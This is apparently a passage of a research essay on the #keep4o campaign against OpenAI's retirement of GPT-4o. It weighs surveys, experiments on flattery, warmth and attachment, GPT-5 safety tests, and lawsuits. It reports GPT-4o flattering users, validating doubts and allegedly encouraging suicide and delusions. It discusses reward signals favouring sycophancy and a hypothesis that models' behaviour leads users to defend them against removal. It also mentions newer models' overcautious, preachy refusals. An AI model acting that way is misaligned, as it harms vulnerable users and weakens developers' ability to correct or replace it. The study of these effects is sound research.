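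Wu checked the labels for reasons by having five language models and one person who had not helped to write the coding rules label 200 posts independently. Agreement between that person and the majority of the models was moderate to good for the six main categories, with kappa ranging from 0.52 for personalised support to 0.80 for the lack of alternatives. Kappa was 0.62 for trust and relational continuity. Nobody has yet tested the labels for themes or demands in the same way. Wu also ran extra searches for categories that the first pass seemed likely to miss, which may have raised some counts more than others.

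Wu signs as an independent researcher, but Wu's independence from the campaign is uncertain. The #Keep4o Community (2026) published results from the same 61,846 posts in a case file sent to OpenAI in May 2026, three months before Wu's paper appeared, so either the campaign had early access to Wu's work or the two had shared data. The campaign counted 4,951 posts that cited a trusted relationship, while Wu later counted 8,403. The share citing the lack of an adequate replacement was 18% in the campaign's results and 28% in Wu's. Trust came first in both, so the order of the reasons may be more reliable than the exact numbers.

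### The protesters' own case

The campaigners mainly argue that people should be able to choose their model, especially if they pay for it. One user in Lai's sample compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. The campaign's website, Keep4o, argued that users had a right to know about changes, and that a technology many people rely on should be stable and predictable.

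The protesters also accuse OpenAI of breaking its word. In a press release of 10 February 2026, the #keep4o community (2026) cited Altman's August promise to give notice and his October statement that there were "no plans to sunset 4o". The community argued that people had renewed subscriptions because of these assurances. The complaint about short notice is the stronger one, because saying there are no plans to retire a model is not a promise to keep it.

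The campaigners also argue that OpenAI encouraged the attachment. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. They say OpenAI sold the model as a companion and then treated the resulting bonds as a disorder. This is one of their stronger arguments, and it is compatible with the hypothesis of indirect advocacy, under which the bonds also result from the developer's choices. The campaigners also resent being mocked, and cite an OpenAI employee's invitation to a "4o funeral".

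Some campaigners accept that GPT-4o could do harm. The Keep4o website said the spring 2025 update blindly agreed with users and amplified their emotions. It linked the update to a teenager's suicide and blamed OpenAI for releasing it. These campaigners evidently don't oppose every correction of the model.

The accessibility argument is that some people with disabilities relied on GPT-4o. Duchesne and Xu (2025) analysed 645 responses in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, which they wrote for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o users reported a disability or health condition, and 65% of those called the model a significant or essential aid. Of 78 autistic users, 90% described it as a "cognitive bridge", meaning that its predictable replies helped them to process information and deal with other people. They valued GPT-4o's consistency,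 so a warmer or more capable successor was not necessarily a substitute.

The survey also covered the router, which the authors consider harmful to disabled users. Among current GPT-4o users with a condition, 55% said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of the router, compared with 35% of other users. In a follow-up survey of 110 disabled users, only 3% said the safety measures had led them to reach out to other people, which the authors describe as the measures' intended effect.

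Duchesne and Xu declare that they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an aid. They published their questions and code and acknowledge that their sample is not representative. They recruited people through #keep4o and a Reddit group for complaints about ChatGPT, and told them that their answers would support advocacy and legal analysis. This makes some of the most striking results hard to interpret. For example, 95% of the disabled respondents who had tried to replace GPT-4o had found no adequate alternative, but people who had happily switched to another model had little reason to be reading #keep4o.

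The evidence on wellbeing is weaker still. Users with a condition rated their lives about 4.1 points higher on a ten-point scale during stable access to GPT-4o than before they used it, and those without one about 3 points higher. They gave these ratings from memory, months after the first removal. Duchesne and Xu also found that reliance on the model accounted for 8.4% of the variation in reported improvement, and compared this with the effect of antidepressants. The comparison is mistaken because antidepressant trials randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, while everyone in this calculation had used GPT-4o. A correlation between reliance and reported improvement can't show how these users would have fared without the model.

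The claim that therapists approve of GPT-4o comes from the same follow-up survey, which began four days after OpenAI announced the retirement. Of the 75 people who answered the question, 47% (about 35) said their therapist or specialist viewed their use of the model positively, and none reported concern. These are patients' accounts of their therapists' opinions. In its press release, the #keep4o community reported the figure as 47% of "surveyed users" rather than 47% of those who answered the question.

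The campaign has also collected testimonials. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* reports that a medical copywriter gathered 722 stories in about nine weeks using a 15-question form. Contributors described finishing doctorates, expanding businesses and recovering from chronic illness. The founder credits GPT-4o with ending nine years of health anxiety, and reports that a psychologist approved its use alongside treatment. The founder also compares the model to a motorway that collapsed in Philadelphia in 2023, arguing that the authorities rushed to reopen it and nobody accused drivers of being too dependent. Some of the benefits may well be real, but the form asked for stories of transformation, so the archive can't show how often the model helped or harmed people.

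The campaign's proposal would limit OpenAI's power to correct the model. In its case file, the #Keep4o Community proposed a separate paid subscription with daily usage limits and a frozen model that OpenAI would never update. In the survey by Duchesne and Xu, 90% of 421 current GPT-4o users wanted a binding commitment to keep it permanently, and 67% wanted the option of an open-source release. Of 108 disabled users, 94% would sign a waiver in place of the router, and 62% would accept unobtrusive safety messages. Most of these users were therefore willing to take on some of the risk themselves, but a permanent commitment would prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the model if it proved more harmful than they believed.

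### How common these views were

Counts of #keep4o posts can't show what the average GPT-4o user thought. If between 100,000 and 700,000 people still used the model each day in early 2026, the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study were equivalent to about 1% to 6% of that number. Some accounts may have belonged to people who never used the model, and many users who missed it may have stayed silent. The campaign's estimate of more than a million posts doesn't show how many people took part, because a small group can post a great deal.

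Studies that didn't start from the hashtag suggest that emotional complaints reached beyond the organised campaign. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit group for ChatGPT and found emotional engagement in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in the week of its release, or 30.5%. Most of the complaints were not identifiably emotional. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a small part of ChatGPT's use produced a much larger part of the protest, as the idea of indirect advocacy would predict.

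The focus of discussion also shifted among people who already had AI companions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of AI companionship, tracked Reddit discussions before and after the GPT-5 release. Posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, a large increase by the usual convention, while posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69.

The wider public's anger seems to have faded sooner than the campaign's. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 Reddit posts about several companies' models. Opinion soured around GPT-5 and recovered around GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, but #keep4o peaked the following February. The researchers also found that attachment isn't necessary for a backlash. The worst shift in their data followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company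 DeepSeek, when the share of negative posts rose 16 percentage points. People complained about censorship, access and reliability.

### Whether the model caused the attachment

The best evidence from posts that GPT-4o itself encouraged attachment is their timing. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional bonds with ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began to increase almost immediately after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The increase began nearly a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery, which suggests that attachment did not depend on that update. The study's monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024.

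But besides changing the model's manner, OpenAI gave GPT-4o to free users, so many more people could form a habit of talking to it. People also post about what seems new or moving, so their posts can change even when their use of a product doesn't. Dai and colleagues looked for turning points only at the dates of twelve major model releases, so a rise with some other cause at about the same time would still have appeared to begin with GPT-4o. They did not claim to have proved causation.

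If the contrast between Japanese and English comments is real, it suggests that something besides the model's behaviour influenced what users wrote. Users' expectations and their willingness to discuss feelings in public may have differed between the two languages, though GPT-4o may also have behaved differently in each.

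## Experiments on flattery, preference and attachment

Experiments can test whether a model's behaviour causes attachment by randomly assigning people to models that behave differently. To interpret them, it helps to separate three things that users may have missed when they lost GPT-4o:

- Flattery, used here as a short word for sycophancy, is agreement or praise that the user may not deserve.
- Warmth is a friendly, personal manner. A warm model can still tell people that they are wrong.
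- Familiarity comes from a shared history. It includes the details a model has stored about a user and the user's own habit of talking to it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew for flattery, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It weights the signals, and the combined score determines which replies the model learns to produce. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

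A simple example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the older signals together score a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while the new signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the new signal has weight w and the older ones share the remaining 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

3w > 2(1 − w), or w > 0.4

Raising w from just below 0.4 to just above it would reverse what the model learns, even though each signal would score replies the same way as before.

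OpenAI did not give its real weights, but it described a similar shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

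OpenAI's checks before launch missed the update's sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Results on the standard behaviour tests were good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

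The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

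Users' approval influenced this update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch, which fits the first step of the indirect advocacy hypothesis. But the wider public liked the update less than the test group had. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, reports that many people complained that the excessive flattery made GPT-4o unusable. Users' objections in April were among the evidence OpenAI considered before withdrawing the update. The update lasted less than a week, too short to explain bonds that people had formed over months.

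### Whether people return to a model that flatters them

Less obvious flattery does seem to attract people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it was. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers, according to other Reddit users, had behaved badly towards someone. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this kind of flattery was neither limited to GPT-4o nor caused by the April update.

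The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply from GPT-4o that took their side or a rewritten reply that said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

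| Outcome | Effect of flattery, imagined dispute | Effect of flattery, live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the model again (1–7) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Quality of the reply (1–7) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its competence (0–7) | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its morals (0–7) | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

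The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In both experiments, people who were flattered rated themselves about 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. People described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Flattery probably works better when people mistake it for an honest opinion, which may explain why they liked this model when so many users disliked the April update.

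Both experiments compared the flattering model with one that took the other side, so part of the difference may reflect people's dislike of criticism. A neutral model would have shown how much flattery adds by itself. Both also measured future use by what participants said they intended to do after a single reading or conversation. People often return to a useful service without feeling attached to it, and neither experiment measured whether participants would object to losing the model.

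The imagined-dispute experiment also varied warmth separately from flattery. Some people read replies written like a close friend's, and others read more machine-like versions of the same advice. The friendly style increased people's trust in the model's morals but didn't change how they judged the dispute. When the style was friendly, flattery also had less effect on people's willingness to return, though the confidence interval for this interaction only just excluded zero. Warmth and flattery therefore have different effects and can't be treated as interchangeable.

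### Warmth over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing attachment. They used Llama 3.1, a model whose weights its developer, Meta, has made available to download, and adjusted its manner from inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. The researchers found a second list, v, that made replies friendlier and more personal when they added it at one layer:

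h′ = h + λv

With λ at 1, the model expressed feelings and interest in the user, and with λ at −1 it was formal and distant. The researchers made five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also randomized whether each person talked about emotional topics or politics, and whether the model had access to summaries of earlier conversations.

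Each week, participants rated on a 100-point scale how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Those with the warmer versions (λ above 0) averaged 6.0 points higher than those with the colder ones (λ below 0). After four weeks, they also scored 5.8 points higher on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). They rated the model 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although participants on average still saw it as more like a tool.

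Meanwhile, people's enjoyment of the warmer models declined. The models' 11-point advantage in how engaging people found them shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People never found them more helpful than the colder versions, and the warmer models produced no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. These results suggest that someone can become more reluctant to lose a model while enjoying it less, so a protest against removal isn't good evidence that the model was serving its users well.

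Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so a moderate amount seems more effective than an extreme one, as with flattery. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, closer to 0.5 than to 1.

Participants' behaviour gave weaker support than their self-reports. At the end of the study they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This share did not differ significantly overall between the warmer and colder versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

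The trial's main limitation is that the warmer versions also flattered more. On a standard sycophancy test, scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Kirk and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can cause attachment, but not how much of the effect came from warmth and how much from flattery. They also tested Llama rather than GPT-4o, though the result doesn't seem specific to Llama.

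### A month with GPT-4o

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with GPT-4o itself, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

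The trial measured emotional dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average after the first week was 1.45. After adjusting for the time people had spent with ChatGPT, the researchers found that dependence at the end of the trial was lower with both voices than with text, by 0.11 points for the expressive voice and 0.07 points for the professional one. The expressive voice did not produce more dependence than the professional one, as it should have if a warmer manner always increased attachment.

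This is weak evidence against an effect of warmth, because the trial did not vary warmth cleanly. Text replies were empathetic more often (47% of messages) than replies in the expressive voice (43%) or the professional voice (29%), so the text version may have been the warmest in its wording, if not in its sound. The adjustment for time could also hide part of an effect. People spent longer with the expressive voice, and if its appeal made them both talk more and depend on it more, adjusting for time would remove some of that effect. The trial did not vary flattery.

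People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already lonely or dependent may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have been the least attached.

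Heavy users assigned to impersonal topics became more dependent than those who could choose their topics. Practical reliance may therefore lead to some of the same feelings as companionship, which makes the two harder to tell apart in a protest.

In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users rarely showed signs such as affection or seeking support, but the top tenth did so regularly, and a few did in more than half of their conversations. The study was observational, so it can't show whether GPT-4o made these people more emotional or attracted people who already were.

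The same researchers surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies. Both heavy users and others appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, which distressed heavy users slightly more. People chose whether to answer, so the survey can't show how common this was. But several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company had some warning, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, of how users might react.

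### Familiarity and the experience of loss

Familiarity is the hardest of the three to study because researchers can't give someone a year-long relationship with a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues varied one part of it, the model's memory of earlier conversations. People rated how well the model remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Yet memory had little or no effect on most outcomes, and raised ratings of how much the model seemed like a friend by only 3 points. Warm models seemed more personalised even without memory. Users may therefore mistake a model's warmth for knowledge of them.

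Continued use may matter more. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, including the cold ones. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so an approaching loss may itself strengthen the feeling. People in the four-week trial were also about twice as likely to say goodbye as a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the model in only one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

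In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 320 users of AI companion apps to imagine that the company had updated the app. They randomly assigned each user to imagine that the companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of the users also read that they could go back to the original. The users then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100.

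| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The cold update increased mourning by 42 points when people could not return to the earlier version. The option to return reduced mourning for a cold companion by only 12 points. It increased mourning when the companion had not changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. These results suggest that familiar users would grieve if a companion lost its warmth. They don't show that warmth created the bond, since every participant already had one. People may also predict their own reactions poorly, and the imagined companion became openly rejecting, which is a much harsher change than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

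Grief also differs from ordinary disappointment with a product. In a survey of 120 users of Replika, a companion app, De Freitas and colleagues found that people expected losing their favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika (75 points for each). But they expected to mourn their Replika more than any app, brand or car, and to mourn only a pet more.

The same research group later analysed what users wrote after real changes. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), the wish to have the old version restored increased both after Replika removed a feature and after OpenAI launched GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that this wish was more common among people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner. This is close to the link the indirect advocacy hypothesis depends on,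 but nobody had assigned these people to their chatbots, and their posts have the same limits as those Lai (2026) studied.

GPT-4o's users may have missed its familiarity even if its replacement was equally warm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models in scripted conversations, although it did not test the full GPT-5. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. Long-term users were attached to it despite these changes, so the continuity of its name and their conversation history may have mattered to them as well as its manner.

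### The missing experiment

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | Nearest measure of wanting to keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattery, and in one experiment a friendly style | Intention to use it again |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth mixed with flattery; memory; topic | Sadness when conversations ended |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, the voice's manner, and topic | Emotional dependence |
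| De Freitas and colleagues | An imagined loss of warmth, and a way back | Expected mourning |

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a model, took it away and measured whether they opposed its removal. Kirk and colleagues came closest because their participants lost access, but a person can be sad about losing a model and still accept its removal. The experiments therefore support the claim that a model's behaviour can make users attached to it, but not yet that it can lead them to defend it.

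A trial could test this with four versions of one model, each either warm or cool and either flattering or candid. The researchers would first need to check that the warm versions did not flatter more than the cool ones. People would use their version daily for about eight weeks. To test familiarity, the researchers could give half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations, and randomly assign people to use the same version throughout or receive it only in the last week.

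The researchers would then announce that they were withdrawing the model and offer a replacement. They would tell some participants that the reason was cost, and others that the model had given harmful advice. All participants could sign a petition to the research team or give up part of their payment to keep the old version. These actions would take effort or money, so they would be better evidence of opposition than a rating of sadness.

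If flattery or warmth leads users to defend a model, more people in the flattery and warmth groups should resist the change, including when the stated reason is a safety fault. If resistance depends only on how long people have used the model, habit would be a better explanation. If resistance is equally common in every group, people may simply dislike having a choice taken away.

Such a trial is feasible. Suppose 10% of people with a candid model signed the petition and 15% of those with a flattering one did. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

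(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Each person's result would count towards the tests of both flattery and warmth, so about 1,400 people would be enough to test either one. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was larger, with 1,820 people completing it. Testing whether flattery and warmth reinforce each other would take about 5,600 people. A group that used no AI, like the one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), would show whether the model had affected people's wellbeing.

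The trial might still miss strongly attached users, who matter most here. If they are a small minority, a sample of the general public would contain few of them, and eight weeks may be too short for people to form the kind of bond that GPT-4o's defenders described. Researchers could recruit heavy users as a separate group, but they would have to obtain informed consent and support anyone distressed by the withdrawal.

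OpenAI is better placed than most to run such an experiment because it already assigns users to different versions of its models in A/B tests. With users' consent, it could record who asks for a version back when a test ends.

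## Was the replacement a correction? Safety tests and lawsuits

Replacing GPT-4o was a correction only if OpenAI did so because it judged the model's behaviour faulty or harmful. Whether GPT-5 behaved better is a separate question, and it affects how much users risked when they got the old model back.

### Sycophancy tests at the launch

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly to remove the sycophancy that had led it to withdraw the April 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. It then compared the latest GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it in ChatGPT.

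In one test, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answered a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and might draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. OpenAI also randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI did not explain the score's units or say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If the same grader was used for both, gpt-5-main may have learned partly to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detected, and subtler kinds could have survived, such as the side-taking that Cheng and colleagues measured in GPT-5 and ten other models. Still, a fall of about 70% in real conversations is large, and the model's behaviour probably did change.

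GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on some tests and worse on others. The share of gpt-5-main's factual claims that contained an error was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-main handled requests for help with illegal acts more safely. But it was significantly worse at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity.

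OpenAI published no measure of emotional dependence at the launch. It wrote that cases of dependence were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare, and that it was still developing tests. So when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it had shown that the new model flattered people less, but not that it treated attached or distressed users better.

### Emotional reliance and distress

OpenAI claimed this further improvement on 26 August 2025, two weeks after it put GPT-4o back in paying users' main menu. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. It also reports over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, but doesn't describe the test. The first lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's suicide was filed the same day, so OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting its current model as safer.

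OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave more detail. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and judged whether each was desirable. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Separately, an automated grader scored two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations of each type.

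| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies from October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o | Automated score, GPT-5 of 15 August | Automated score, GPT-5 of 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians preferred GPT-5 in every category, but they were judging the version released on 3 October, not the one that replaced GPT-4o in August. The 15 August version did badly on two of the three automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, which partly accounts for the poor results. The addendum gives no scores for GPT-4o, so the tests can't show whether the August model was an improvement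 on GPT-4o.

Combining the published percentages doesn't help. Suppose GPT-4o gave 100 undesired replies in difficult conversations about psychosis or mania. On the clinicians' figures, the October GPT-5 would have given 61. OpenAI also estimated that the October update had reduced such replies by 65% from the level of the August version, which would put the August version at

61 / 0.35 ≈ 174

That would make it far worse than GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI's statement of 26 August implies a figure below 75. The most likely explanation is that the percentages aren't comparable. Clinicians produced the 39% figure from a selected set of replies, while the 65% figure is an estimate from ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

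Attached users also tend to have long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation got longer. In October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but gave no equivalent figure for GPT-4o.

### The reasons OpenAI gave, and when

| Date | Stated reason for removing GPT-4o | Safety claims about its successors |
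|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 would be one system in place of several models | Less sycophancy, fewer factual errors |
| Mid-August 2025 | Simplicity, according to Turley | None in his explanation of the removal |
| 26 August 2025 | None | Less emotional reliance, better replies in emergencies |
| 27 October 2025 | None | 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies |
| 29 January 2026 | Low use, and successors that now offered what users had missed | None |

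In these statements, OpenAI never connected the safety improvements to the decision to remove GPT-4o. A company can make a new product safer and discontinue the old one for an unrelated reason.

The commercial reason was plausible on its own. OpenAI planned to merge GPT-5's fast and reasoning models into a single model, and keeping a menu of old models would have defeated the purpose. OpenAI also removed o3, which had no comparable reputation for flattery. It let Pro subscribers keep GPT-4o, which would be odd if it thought the model too harmful to offer.

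OpenAI's silence about safety in January 2026 is harder to interpret, because a company defending itself against lawsuits over a model has good reason not to call that model faulty. But OpenAI also wrote that it was working to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models, so it evidently thought some of the users' complaints about those models were justified.

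### An outside comparison

In March 2026, Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs, a psychology research company in Liverpool, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Their paper, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of ChatGPT's main GPT-5 model.

A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each ten messages long. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The other six covered situations typical of AI companionship, such as a romantic advance or a teenager looking for a friend. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. Their company's automated grader, a language model given written clinical criteria, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

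| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

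The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were equal, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. The newer models were better at crisis detection, meaning they more often noticed and responded to signs of danger. They were worse at advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical questions to professionals. They also scored slightly lower on reliability, which covers accuracy and suitable referrals.

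The two main changes were about equally large. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a conversation from one model outscores a conversation from another, minus the probability of the reverse. It was 0.36 in favor of GPT-5-mini for crisis detection and 0.36 in favor of GPT-4o for advice safety. The weighted total did not differ significantly between the models, even though it gives crisis detection the most weight.

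GPT-4o had some serious failures that the averages don't show. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, its crisis detection averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it missed the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retiree became dependent on the chatbot, and GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the conversation about panic attacks, where its advice safety averaged 7.64 compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

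The Keemans suggest that users remembered GPT-4o as more empathetic because its replies varied more, so its best moments stood out. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63. The scores for o4-mini varied more than either model's, at 0.81, yet it inspired no comparable campaign. The Keemans say this is because few ordinary users talked to it.

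A simpler possibility is that the study failed to detect what users described as empathy. The researchers instructed all three models to "be warm", which may have removed a difference that users noticed in ChatGPT. None of the six measures was designed to detect flattery either, and OpenAI's tests indicate that flattery did change.

No human clinician checked the automated scores, and the grader belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded. Most empathy scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers also used the API, so they may have tested a 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of the one users were defending. They tested GPT-5-mini instead of the main GPT-5 model, so the results are only a rough guide to what changed in ChatGPT. The results do suggest that OpenAI reduced the risk of the model failing to notice a crisis but increased another,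 less dangerous risk.

### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that spring. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people he loved and encouraged his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

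Lawyers filed seven more suits on 6 November for six adults and one 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In an amended complaint, lawyers for Jacob Irwin, a subscriber, identified ChatGPT-4o as the "specific defective product at issue" (Tech Justice Law, 2025).

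Some later suits concern harm to people other than the user. In April 2026 a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported her claim that he had used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients.

In February 2026, ten days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped many of the cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

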